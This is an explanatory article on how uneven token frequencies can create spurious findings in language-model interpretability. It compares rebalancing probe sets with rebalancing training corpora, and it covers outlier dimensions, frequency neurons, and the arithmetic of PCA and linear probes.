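# Token-frequency confounds in interpretability: rebalancing probe and training corpora as a control

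## Token frequency, the two corpora and the question at issue

A token-frequency confound is a source of error in interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers in this field often report that some part of a language model does a particular job, such as recognising plural nouns or copying a name from earlier in the text. But some words are thousands of times more common than others, and a part that seems to recognise plurals may actually be reacting to words that were rare in the model's training text. One check is to rebalance the text so that frequency no longer differs between the things being compared, then measure again. Researchers can rebalance either the text that trained the model or the text they use to study it, and rebalancing one answers a different question from rebalancing the other.

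### Tokens and how unevenly they occur

A language model processes text as tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokenizer splits it into. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one may be split into several. For example, "vulnerable" is split into "v", "ulner" and "able" in one of the film reviews used as training text in *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024). The most common way to build a tokenizer's vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, so frequency affects the vocabulary before the model's training begins.

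A token's frequency is how often it occurs in a given corpus, usually per million tokens. These frequencies are very uneven. According to Zipf's law, the *r*th most common word in a text occurs roughly 1/*r* times as often as the most common word.

f(r) ≈ f(1) / r

In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of", the second most common word, occurs 36,411 times. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as Zipf's law states, the 100 most common tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 make up a little over 45% of the text, and the rarest 25,000 make up about 6%.

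Zipf's law is only approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 texts from Project Gutenberg, and the most successful version fitted somewhat over 40% of them. The skew holds much more reliably than the exact curve, even when the unit of counting changes. Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, found a power law whether they counted forms like "dog" and "dogs" separately or together. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, showed that repeated byte-pair merging also drives token frequencies towards Zipf's law. *Pragmatic Constraint on Distributional Semantics* (2022) reports that with vocabularies of around a million tokens, much larger than those above, the curve bends and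 looks more like two Zipf curves joined together.

Because of the skew, researchers usually put frequency on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal ratios. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for Pythia, a family of openly published models. They counted tokens in The Pile, the public corpus those models were trained on, and divided the frequency range into bands that each span a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The skew also means that two word lists drawn up for another purpose will seldom match in frequency by chance.

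### What researchers look for inside a model

Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer reads and revises. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, the list has 512 entries and there are six layers. A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains to read a property off those numbers: given the activations for "cats", it should output "plural". (The probe set is something else, in spite of the name. It is the collection of inputs that an analyst runs through the finished model, with or without a classifier.)

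A component is any part the analyst singles out. It might be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations, or an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It might also be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active items from a large dictionary. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron that fires on plural nouns across languages.

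Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on one task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) identified a circuit for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with eight attention heads each. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In their circuit, ten neurons activate strongly on a plural subject like "keys", one attention head carries that information to the end of the phrase, and eight more neurons at that position influence which verb the model predicts.

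Ablation is how one finds out whether a component matters: take away its output, or replace it with something uninformative, and see what the model loses. Yao and colleagues replaced activations with their average over many sentences, which goes by the name of mean ablation. Their yardstick was the gap *G* between the log-probabilities of the right verb and the wrong one, and they scored a circuit's necessity as

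(G − G after ablation) / G

The intact model had a gap of 3.48. Ablating the circuit reduced it to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. They also ran the converse test, where they gave the circuit the activations from a sentence's twin ("key" for "keys", or the reverse) and changed nothing else. This moved the verb preference 83% of the way to the twin's.

A component can respond to something in the text without affecting the model's output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, removed plural features from the subject nouns in Pythia-70m, and the model produced singular verbs. But they also found that some of the features the model marks on plural nouns have no effect on the verb when altered. A probe, or a list of the words that make a neuron fire, supports only the claim that a component responds to something.

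### Where frequency gets in

Frequency enters during training and then again during analysis.

During training, a model may see a common token thousands of times and a rare one perhaps only a handful of times. Pinto and colleagues trained four models, with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, on IMDB film reviews and tracked each token separately. The models learned common tokens faster and predicted them better. The gap widened with weight decay, a routine setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the ordinary average loss from 0.051 to 0.068, but increased an average that counts every token type equally from 0.066 to 0.163. Predictions therefore worsened mostly for rare tokens, which the usual training curve barely shows.

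These effects also appear in tasks that have nothing to do with frequency. In literal copying, the model sees a sequence of random tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The rule is the same for all tokens, but *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that accuracy declines as tokens get rarer, in both the Pythia and Llama families. The Llama models show a further sharp drop where 28,000 extra tokens begin in the vocabulary. Those tokens are both rare and non-English, so we can't tell from the drop alone which property causes it. Researchers have also found model components tied to frequency itself, such as the embedding feature in *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity* and the "token frequency neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

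The model's weights are already fixed when an analyst studies it, but the analyst chooses the probe set and measures the model only on those inputs. A contributor to the discussion of *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* calls this a general weakness of any method that computes its results from a model's behaviour on a selected dataset. Ablation has this weakness too. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a chosen set of sentences, and if nine in ten of those have singular subjects, the "neutral" replacement is very nearly a singular one. Ablating a head that carries number would then appear to have little effect on singular sentences and a large effect on plural ones.

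### A head that responds to plurals

In a constructed example, an analyst runs 200 singular nouns and 200 plural nouns through a model, each noun once, and records how strongly a certain attention head responds. The average response is 1.0 for the singulars and 2.0 for the plurals, so the analyst reports that the head is specialized for plural nouns.

The plurals on the list are rarer than the singulars in the training corpus, although every noun appears exactly once in the probe set. A typical singular occurs 100 times per million training tokens and a typical plural 10 times. The head would produce the same averages if it did not respond to grammatical number at all and its response rose by 1.0 for every tenfold drop in training frequency.

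Frequency is a confound here because it differs between the two groups and can affect the measurement by itself. The data so far fit equally well with a head that responds to plurals and one that responds to rare words, and testing another thousand nouns with the same imbalance wouldn't help distinguish them. Testing singular nouns as rare as the plurals, or plurals as common as the singulars, would help. Such nouns exist, and *The Access to Grammatical Number in Spanish Children and Adults* notes, for example, that Spanish *dientes* ("teeth") is much more frequent than *diente*.

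Research on how people produce plurals has run into the same problem. In *Plural dominance and the production of determiner-noun phrases in French*, Beyersmann, Biedermann and colleagues (2018) asked French speakers to name pictures of one object or several. Plurals took longer (t = 2.29), but pictures of several objects are also more visually complex. When the researchers added ratings of visual complexity to the analysis, complexity predicted the delay (t = 5.32) and the effect of number almost disappeared (t = 0.18). The original slowdown is therefore not evidence that plurals are harder to produce, although such a small experiment, with 24 participants and five unusable recordings, doesn't prove that number has no effect.

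Balancing a probe set for one property doesn't balance it for others. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs of sentences with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, but "keys" could still be a rarer token than "key". Their causal tests address much of this concern, since it isn't obvious why a component that tracked only rarity would turn "is" into "are". The imaginary analyst has only recorded responses and can't use this argument.

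### Three possible answers

Asking whether the plural head is structural or an artefact of the data conflates three different situations, since "the data" could mean either the probe set or the training corpus.

In one of them, the head doesn't distinguish plurals from singulars, and the apparent preference comes from the analyst's choice of nouns. This is a **probe-set artefact**, and matching the nouns for frequency removes it.

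Alternatively, the head may really respond to plurals, even next to equally rare singulars, but the model developed it only because plurals were rarer in the training corpus. This would be a **frequency-driven mechanism**, which could arise because a model gains from treating the common case as the default. Yao and colleagues found that early in training, Pythia models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was. In the finished pythia-1b, the subject neurons in the circuit respond strongly to plurals and treat singular nouns about the same as words that aren't nouns. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that plural features in Pythia-70m steer the verb well and singular features less so, which suggests that the model marks plurals and leaves singulars unmarked. The model may have adopted "singular unless marked" because singulars are more common, or because English adds a visible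 ending to most plurals, in which case frequency has little to do with it. Examining the finished model won't distinguish these explanations, because both lead to the same weights.

The remaining possibility is a **frequency-robust mechanism**, in which the head favors plurals on a balanced probe set and a model trained on a balanced corpus develops the same preference.

| | Original model, balanced probe set | Model retrained on a balanced corpus, balanced probe set |
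|---|---|---|
| Probe-set artefact | No preference for plurals | No preference left to explain |
| Frequency-driven mechanism | Preference remains | Preference gone |
| Frequency-robust mechanism | Preference remains | Preference remains |

These are the clean cases. Real effects may shrink without vanishing, or even grow if rarity had been working against them.

Rebalancing the probe set therefore separates the artefact from the two real mechanisms, and it takes little compute because the model isn't retrained. But it can't show why the model learned what it did, because the nouns in the new probe set are still processed by weights trained on the old token frequencies. Separating a frequency-driven mechanism from a frequency-robust one requires changing those frequencies and retraining the model.

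Retraining without first rebalancing the probe set can mislead the analyst, as the plural head shows. Suppose the head actually responds to rare words and has no plural mechanism. If the analyst retrains on a corpus in which the plurals on the list are as common as the singulars, then runs the old probe set, the preference disappears because those plurals are no longer rare. The analyst wrongly records a frequency-driven plural mechanism. If the new corpus instead balances plurals and singulars only in total, the plurals on the list may still be rare. The preference then survives retraining, and the analyst wrongly records a plural mechanism that is robust to frequency.

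### Robust is weaker than forced

Even if the plural head passes both tests, balancing frequency doesn't establish the much stronger claim that any model with this arrangement of layers and heads would have to end up with such a head.

The agreement circuits give some reason for caution about attributing a circuit to the architecture. In pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 (counting from zero) carried most of the number information early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The architecture didn't change, so it can't have determined which head mattered most. It might still determine the method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) offers some support for this, finding that the overall algorithm stays the same while the heads that implement it change, and that the algorithm tends to recur across model sizes. But models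 of different sizes in one family share a training corpus as well as a general design, so we can't tell from their similarity which of the two is responsible. Yao and colleagues also cite earlier work that found components for number agreement in LSTMs, an older type of network, so handling agreement doesn't require a transformer.

In a frequency-balanced English corpus, most plurals still end in "-s" and verbs still agree with them. If the same architecture were trained on a language that doesn't mark plurals on nouns or verbs, there would be little reason to expect a plural-noun head, even if that head had been robust to frequency in English. Evidence that such a head is "forced" would have to come from experiments like that one, along with repeated training runs and deliberate changes to the architecture.

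## What language models encode about token frequency

Language models carry information in several places about how common each token is. Without it, the suspicion that a "plural" head is really responding to rare words would be implausible. Some of this information affects what a model predicts, and some may be only a by-product of training.

### A direction in the embedding matrix

A model's embedding matrix stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The model looks up this vector whenever the token appears in the input. The unembedding matrix converts the final activations into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

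In *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity*, Sean Osier looked for a direction in these matrices along which tokens are ordered by frequency. He counted tokens in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, because most developers don't release their training text. He computed the principal components of each matrix, which are perpendicular axes that account for the variation among its vectors, and tested each axis for a relationship with log frequency. He kept the axes that were significant after correcting for the number of tests, then combined them into a single direction with a final regression.

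Osier found such a direction in 20 models with between 10 million and 70 billion parameters. A token's position along it typically correlated with log frequency at about 0.9. The correlation was weakest in the CodeGemma models, and Osier suspects that OpenWebText is a poor stand-in for the text they were trained on. To check this against a known corpus, he trained two small models on Shakespeare and got his highest correlation. But those models read one character at a time, so their vocabularies have only a few dozen entries, and a regression fits a few dozen points more easily than 50,000.

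A commenter asked whether the models had learned this direction. Training has little chance to change the vector of a token that hardly ever appears, so the vector may stay near its random starting point. Rarity would then be the absence of everything the model learns about other tokens. Osier agreed that a model can't learn anything about a token it never sees, and added that tokens seen only once or twice fit the direction badly. The two rarest tokens in his Shakespeare model were large outliers.

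His reply counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the direction only separates untrained tokens from trained ones. Such a direction wouldn't rank the trained tokens among themselves, and a correlation of 0.9 would be hard to reach without some such ranking. But training changes common tokens' vectors more often than rare ones', so the direction could still reflect how much training each vector received, and the rest of the model might not use it.

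In his only causal test, Osier added multiples of the direction to GPT-2 Small's final activations. Pushing towards rare tokens changed the top prediction from "Paris" to "Cologne", and pushing the other way produced "London" and then "New". These changes took much larger multiples than other features usually need. The result also follows almost automatically from how he built the direction. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and he chose the direction so that the vectors of common tokens point along it. Adding it to the final activations therefore raises those tokens' logits. The test shows that the direction can change the output, but it isn't evidence that the model normally uses it.

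### Outlier dimensions

The last layer provides better evidence that models use information about token frequency. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 passages of 100 words. In each model they looked for outlier dimensions, which are entries in the last layer's list of activations that rank among the most extreme 1% for at least half of the passages. The models had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand entries, and the researchers then set them to zero.

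| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact and ablated | Distinct tokens predicted, intact and ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0%, 34.3% | 7,504, 11,116 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6%, 41.9% | 6,334, 7,098 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2%, 41.8% | 8,034, 12,030 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1%, 41.0% | 8,317, 13,320 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9%, 32.2% | 8,171, 11,233 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7%, 42.5% | 7,911, 9,026 |
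| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4%, 48.0% | 8,229, 8,539 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4%, 30.2% | 8,029, 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions made predictions less accurate and more varied. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When every dimension except the outliers was zeroed, Pythia-12b predicted only 195 distinct tokens and answered "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was still right 4.7% of the time, but "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

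This evidence is causal, and the researchers also identified the mechanism. A logit is a sum of contributions from all the dimensions, so they could separate the outliers' share from the rest. When pythia-12b predicted "States", its outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit for "the", much as they did when it predicted "the". The model predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions favored it by more than the outliers favored "the". The outliers therefore add a nearly constant bonus to the logits of common tokens, which the other dimensions must outweigh when a different token fits the context.

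A constant bonus is easy to miss because mean ablation leaves an activation nearly unchanged if it hardly varies. An analyst could wrongly conclude that these dimensions do nothing.

The other three models suggest that this mechanism isn't universal. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the outliers' contributions to the logits roughly cancel, and ablating them barely reduces accuracy. In stable-12b, ablating them reduces accuracy greatly, but the model then predicts fewer distinct tokens. Macocco and colleagues estimated frequencies from WikiText-103, the source of their passages, because most of the training corpora weren't available.

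Training checkpoints of pythia-12b show that the model favored common tokens before its outlier dimensions became responsible for that preference. At step 500, it had only one outlier dimension but already predicted just 667 distinct tokens and overused words like "the" and "and". By step 3,000 it had 22 outlier dimensions, but ablating them had little effect until later in training. By step 16,000, ablating them lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

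### Neurons for common and rare tokens

A year earlier, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* had described individual neurons that act through token frequency. When a model is unsure what comes next, its predictions tend to resemble the plain frequencies of tokens in its training corpus. To find neurons that adjust this resemblance, the researchers counted tokens in The Pile and defined a frequency direction among the logits of Pythia-410M. Its entry for token *i* is

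v_i = log p_i − average of log p over the vocabulary

where p_i is the token's share of the corpus. They mean-ablated each neuron in the last layer and measured the change in loss, the model's prediction error. Then they repeated the ablation but restored the logits' component along *v* to its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through the frequency direction. For five highlighted neurons this part was substantial, and the researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

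One of the five, neuron 417 in layer 23, brings the model's predictions closer to the corpus frequencies when it is more active. Its output weights suggest that it does this by suppressing common tokens, which the model predicts more often than they occur in the corpus. Macocco and colleagues found the same excess in pythia-12b. An analyst who noticed only that neuron 417 promotes rare tokens might call it a rare-word neuron and miss its role in regulating confidence.

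*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) identified a small group of neurons with unusually strong influence on rare-token predictions. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) examined how such neurons are organized in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Liu mean-ablated last-layer neurons and ranked them by how much the loss changed. For common tokens, influence fell down the ranking along a power law. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons, which Liu calls plateau neurons, had clearly more influence than the power law predicts.

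Liu found no sign that plateau neurons form a separate module with its own supply of information. In Pythia-410M, they were no more likely than random neurons to form groups that activate together (modularity scores of 0.03 to 0.05, compared with 0.04 for random neurons). Particular attention heads didn't seem to route rare tokens to them either. Removing the most influential head lowered their activation by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head and 42.1% for all the heads in a layer. However, removing one head at a time can miss a function that several heads share, because the remaining heads may compensate.

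The case against clustering is weaker than the case against routing. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) used a different measure of clustering on five models, and the plateau neurons scored higher than random neurons in all five (0.27 to 0.39, against 0.15 to 0.19). The difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B, and they concluded that the neurons are distributed. But scores around twice the random level are weak evidence that there are no modules. The two papers also give identical figures for how similar attention is for rare and common tokens, so those figures aren't independent confirmation.

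The ablations are causal evidence that plateau neurons affect rare-token predictions. The clustering and the comparison of attention patterns are correlational, and Liu describes the findings as correlational overall. The label "rare-token neuron" may also be wrong, because rare tokens are more often names, technical terms or fragments of words, and a neuron might respond to one of those properties instead of rarity. Liu matched rare and common tokens for length, part of speech and position in the sentence, but acknowledges that this doesn't fully control for meaning. *Distributed Specialization* leaves out the rarest tokens because their results were erratic, and the objection about untrained vectors is most serious for those tokens.

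### How training produces these effects

None of this requires anyone to design a frequency mechanism. The usual training objective treats common and rare tokens differently at every step. After each prediction, plain gradient descent changes the unembedding vector of token *v* by an amount proportional to

(y_v − p_v) × h

Here *h* is the list of final activations, p_v is the probability the model gave to the token, and y_v is 1 if the token was correct and 0 otherwise. If a token occurs 100 times per million, training pushes its unembedding vector towards *h* in 100 of every million predictions and slightly away from *h* in the other 999,900. The vectors of rare tokens therefore move away from typical activations for most of training, and they tend to move in the same direction. This alone could produce a frequency direction in the unembedding.

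In the embedding matrix, by contrast, the data updates a token's vector only when that token appears in the input. The commenter's explanation of untouched vectors therefore fits models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. It fits less well when a model uses one matrix for both, because even a token that never occurs still gets the small pushes away. Osier found the frequency direction in both kinds of matrix, so untouched vectors can't be the whole explanation.

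Weight decay adds to the imbalance. In the common optimizer AdamW, each step changes a weight *w* to

(1 − ηλ)w + update from the data

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The shrinkage happens at every step, whether or not the token has appeared. Common tokens get regular updates that make up for it, but rare tokens can go a long time without one. Pinto and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with a learning rate that started at 0.00005 and then declined along a cosine curve. With λ at 1.0, and assuming the rate fell to zero, an embedding subject to decay that got no updates would lose about 22% of its length.

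Weight decay raised the loss mainly on tokens that had occurred only one to three times as the next token, and hardly at all on those that had occurred about 20,000 to 59,000 times. Accuracy averaged over token types stayed close to 98.8% even at λ = 1.0, so the models usually still ranked the right token first, and the loss rose mainly because they assigned it a lower probability.

Those scores come from the training text. The models trained for 10,000 steps of 64 samples, or roughly 25 passes through 25,000 reviews, so the scores mostly measure how well they retained that text. Pinto and colleagues set the weight decay themselves, so its effect on the loss is causal. They didn't vary how often each token appeared, so other differences between rare and common tokens could explain part of the gap.

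### Facts that become linear and copying that gets worse

Frequency can also determine whether an analyst finds a component at all. Many interpretability methods search for linear structure. For example, they might look for one matrix *W* and one vector *b* that take the activations for any musician to the activations for that musician's instrument:

o ≈ Ws + b

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) fits maps of this kind to factual relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, using eight examples for each relation. It tests each map by using it to edit the model's activations. For example, an edit meant to change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar succeeds if the model then outputs "guitar". A map's causality score is the share of its edits that succeed.

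Counts of how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training text correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Causality scores were consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs co-occurred, on average, more than about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps by then. With only three models, it's unclear how the threshold depends on model size.

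The link between the causality score and frequency is correlational. The edits show that a map can control the model's answer, but the researchers didn't retrain a model with different co-occurrence counts. Relations such as a country's largest city and a star's constellation also differ in more ways than how often people write about them. The thresholds apply to how often pairs co-occur, so two lists of words with equal token frequencies could still fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

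The constellation relation is an exception. Its pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B's linear map scored 44%, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. The model evidently retrieves many of these rare facts by some means that a single linear map doesn't capture well, so an analyst who relied on linear maps might wrongly conclude that it has a mechanism only for common facts.

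Copying random tokens doesn't depend on memorized facts. *Illusion or Algorithm?* describes a copying experiment that sampled tokens from successive blocks of 1,000 entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Tokens that byte-pair encoding creates early have low positions and are usually more common. Models copied rarer tokens less accurately, with a correlation between accuracy and position of −0.70 in Pythia-1.4B and −0.76 in Pythia-12B. Models with at least 410 million parameters copied common whole words correctly 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

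At step 1,000, Pythia-12B could copy common tokens much better than rare ones. The gap had narrowed by steps 2,000 to 4,000 and later stabilized without closing. This evidence is also correlational, and vocabulary position is only a proxy for frequency, partly because developers often train the tokenizer on a different corpus. Whole words may also be easier to copy than the fragments and odd strings elsewhere in the vocabulary. Even if frequency is responsible for the gap, the scores don't show where in the model it arises.

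### What a correlation with frequency leaves open

Suppose the analyst from the constructed example checks the plural head against the training corpus and finds that its response follows log frequency closely. That correlation alone doesn't justify dismissing the head as an artefact.

The head might be part of a real frequency mechanism, like the outlier dimensions, in which case only the label "plural" is wrong. It might actually respond to plurals, which are the rarer nouns on the list. Or it might pick up the frequency direction in the embeddings and pass it on to layers that don't use it. All three would produce the same correlation on that list.

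Ablation can help with the last of these by showing whether the head affects the model's predictions, but it won't necessarily distinguish the other two. If removing the head makes the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" after the rarer plural nouns, the model may have lost information about grammatical number, or it may have lost something it needs for rare words in general.

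## How an unbalanced probe set creates an apparent component

An analyst can get a misleading result even without a list of plurals. Researchers often start without a hypothesis, run text through a model, pool the activations from one layer and compute the directions in which those activations vary most. The make-up of the text affects which directions rank highest. For principal component analysis, a standard method of this kind, a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

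### Splitting the variance by token type

Each token in the probe set yields one list of activations, which we can treat as a point *x* in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average point μ from all of them, a step known as centring. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which the centred points spread out most. The next component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to PC1, and so on. All of these directions come from the covariance matrix

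C = average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

Along a direction *u* of length 1, the variance is uᵀCu.

People tend to read the top components as the main things a layer represents. But the average in C runs over occurrences, so a word that makes up a fifth of the probe set also makes up a fifth of the average. Let p_t be the share of the probe set that belongs to token type *t* (all the occurrences of "the", for example) and μ_t the average activation for that type. Let W_t be the covariance among its occurrences, which differ because their contexts differ. Now write each x − μ as (x − μ_t) + (μ_t − μ) and multiply out. The cross terms cancel, because x − μ_t averages zero within each type, and this leaves

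C = Σ p_t W_t + Σ p_t (μ_t − μ)(μ_t − μ)ᵀ

where both sums run over token types. The W_t terms are variation within types, and the rest is variation between them. For given contexts, the model determines where the averages μ_t lie, but the analyst determines the shares.

Suppose one type has share *p*, and its average differs from the average of everything else by the vector *d*. The overall mean then lies a fraction *p* of the way along *d*, so the type sits at (1 − p)d from it and everything else sits, on average, at −pd. Between them they contribute

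p(1 − p)² ddᵀ + (1 − p)p² ddᵀ = p(1 − p) ddᵀ

which adds p(1 − p)|d|² to the variance along *d*.

In a constructed example, the token's direction *d* has length 5, and the background variance along it is 1. A second direction, perpendicular to *d*, tracks how formal the text is and has a variance of 2 for every token type. If the token makes up 20% of the probe set, the variance along *d* is 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 5, and PCA ranks *d* first. If the token makes up 2% of the probe set and the model is unchanged, the variance along *d* is 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 = 1.49, and PCA ranks the formality direction first.

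| Token's share of the probe set | Variance along *d* | First component | Variance along *d* without centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.49 | Formality | 1.5 |
| 7% | 2.63 | Token | 2.75 |
| 20% | 5 | Token | 6 |
| 50% | 7.25 | Token | 13.5 |
| 80% | 5 | Token | 21 |
| 98% | 1.49 | Formality | 25.5 |

The token's direction overtakes formality when the token's share reaches about 4.2%. "The" makes up about 7% of the words in the Brown Corpus, so with a displacement of this length, its direction would rank first in ordinary English text even without oversampling.

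The variance peaks when the token's share p is one half, because p(1 − p) is largest there, at 0.25. Above that share, the other tokens are the minority, and adding more of the token reduces the variance. An analyst who suspects over-representation and tests for it by adding more of the token may therefore see the component shrink and wrongly conclude that over-representation did not cause it.

The displacement is real. The vector *d* is as long at a share of 2% as it was at 20%, and ablating it might affect the model's predictions just as much. But its ranking comes from the makeup of the probe set, and so does any impression that the layer mainly represents this token.

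### Many tokens at once

Training frequency can produce such a component through thousands of token types together. Suppose the average activation for a type shifts by a vector *g* for every tenfold rise in its training frequency *f*, as it might if the frequency direction in the embeddings persists into later layers. The variation between types then adds

|g|² × variance of log₁₀ f

along *g*, where the variance is over the tokens in the probe set. If half of them occur 10 times per million training tokens and the other half 1,000 times, the variance of log frequency is 1. If they all come from one band with a ratio of 3.5 to 1, like those of Makou and colleagues, and spread evenly across it on the logarithmic scale, the variance is about 0.025. The choice of words has changed the frequency component's variance by a factor of 40.

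The noun list from the plural example is close to the worst case because half its items are singular and half are plural. If the groups differ only in how rare their words are, the variance due to rarity is largest when the groups are the same size. Balancing the number of items can therefore make a frequency difference more prominent.

### The mean also depends on frequency

Some analyses skip the centring step. The matrix is then C + μμᵀ, which adds |μ|² to the variance along the mean. Because μ is the sum of p_t μ_t over all types, this extra term also depends on the shares. The last column of the table assumes that the other tokens average zero, so μ = pd. The variance along *d* then keeps rising with the token's share and reaches 25.5 at 98%, compared with 1.49 in the centred analysis.

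Centring removes this term, but it requires choosing how to weight the mean. An embedding matrix has one row per token type, so the ordinary mean of its rows treats all words as equally common. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) weighted each word by its frequency when computing the mean and covariance of word vectors. They then whitened the vectors, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. They tested how well similarities between the resulting sentence vectors matched human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

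GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 46.2 on sentence similarity before any treatment. Whitening raised the score to 52.2 with equal weights and 66.9 with frequency weights. Centring alone lowered it to 45.2 with equal weights and raised it to 52.3 with frequency weights. The vectors were the same each time, so the differences between the two versions of each treatment come entirely from the weights. The higher scores don't make frequency weights correct for interpretability, where the aim isn't to score well on sentence similarity. Even on that task, Yokoi and colleagues got better scores when they took the frequencies from the evaluation text instead of a general corpus.

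When activations come from running text, each occurrence of a word is a separate row, so words that are more frequent in the probe set get more rows. But giving every word one row doesn't remove frequency information from the vectors. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that the top two principal directions of word vectors encode word frequency even when each word is counted once, and *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) describes the same pattern in two transformer models, BERT and XLNet.

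### When a few tokens hold most of the variance

A token type with a tiny share can still dominate if its displacement is large enough, because the formula squares the displacement. This happens in real models with massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models run on Wikipedia paragraphs.

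In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each paragraph reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The researchers cut paragraphs to 128 tokens. If one activation in 128 came from a first position, and these positions accounted for all of PC1, they would have to be displaced by about 65 times the typical spread in all the other directions combined. Doing the same in Qwen-2.5-7B hardly helped, as PC1 still held 99.7%, so a researcher can't assume the responsible tokens are always in the same place.

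Sometimes a single input token determines whether the outliers appear. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) tested several Gemma models on a short sentence with and without the special token that marks the beginning of a text. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, massive activations appeared only with the marker. Including or omitting the marker could therefore produce quite different top components for the same model. The marker is also useful, since all the Gemma models predicted text worse without it.

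These cases confirm the arithmetic, but they involve position and special tokens, so they don't show that ordinary differences in word frequency produce displacements nearly as large.

### Probes and differences of means

Labels don't solve the problem. A common way to find a direction for plurals is to average the activations for plural nouns, average those for singular nouns and subtract. Suppose each activation is a common part, plus a vector *c* if the noun is plural, plus *g* times the noun's log frequency, plus noise. The difference of means is then, apart from the noise,

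v = c + g × (mean log₁₀ f of plurals − mean log₁₀ f of singulars)

The plurals in the constructed example are ten times rarer than the singulars, so *v* = *c* − *g*. If the layer carries no information about number, *c* is zero and *v* is a direction for rarity, but it will still separate the two lists.

Unlike a principal component, a difference of means doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the two classes, so 40 plurals and 400 singulars give the same expected direction as 200 of each. But it does depend on which nouns are in each class and how often each appears. If one noun accounts for 20% of the plural examples and lies 5 units from the average of the other plurals, it moves the plural mean, and therefore *v*, by one unit.

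A linear probe assigns a weight to each activation, and it can pick up even more frequency than a difference of means. When both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best weights are

w = W⁻¹v

where W is now the covariance within the classes. The inverse gives more weight to activations that vary little within a class, since they are the more reliable cue. Imagine one activation that tracks number and another that tracks rarity, with class averages that differ by 1 on both. The number activation has a variance of 1 within each class. The rarity activation has a variance of only 0.1, because the singulars are all about equally common and so are the plurals. A difference of means weights the two equally, but the probe gives rarity ten times the weight of number. With a mixture of common and rare nouns in each class, and hence a variance of 2 on the rarity activation, the probe would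 give rarity half the weight of number.

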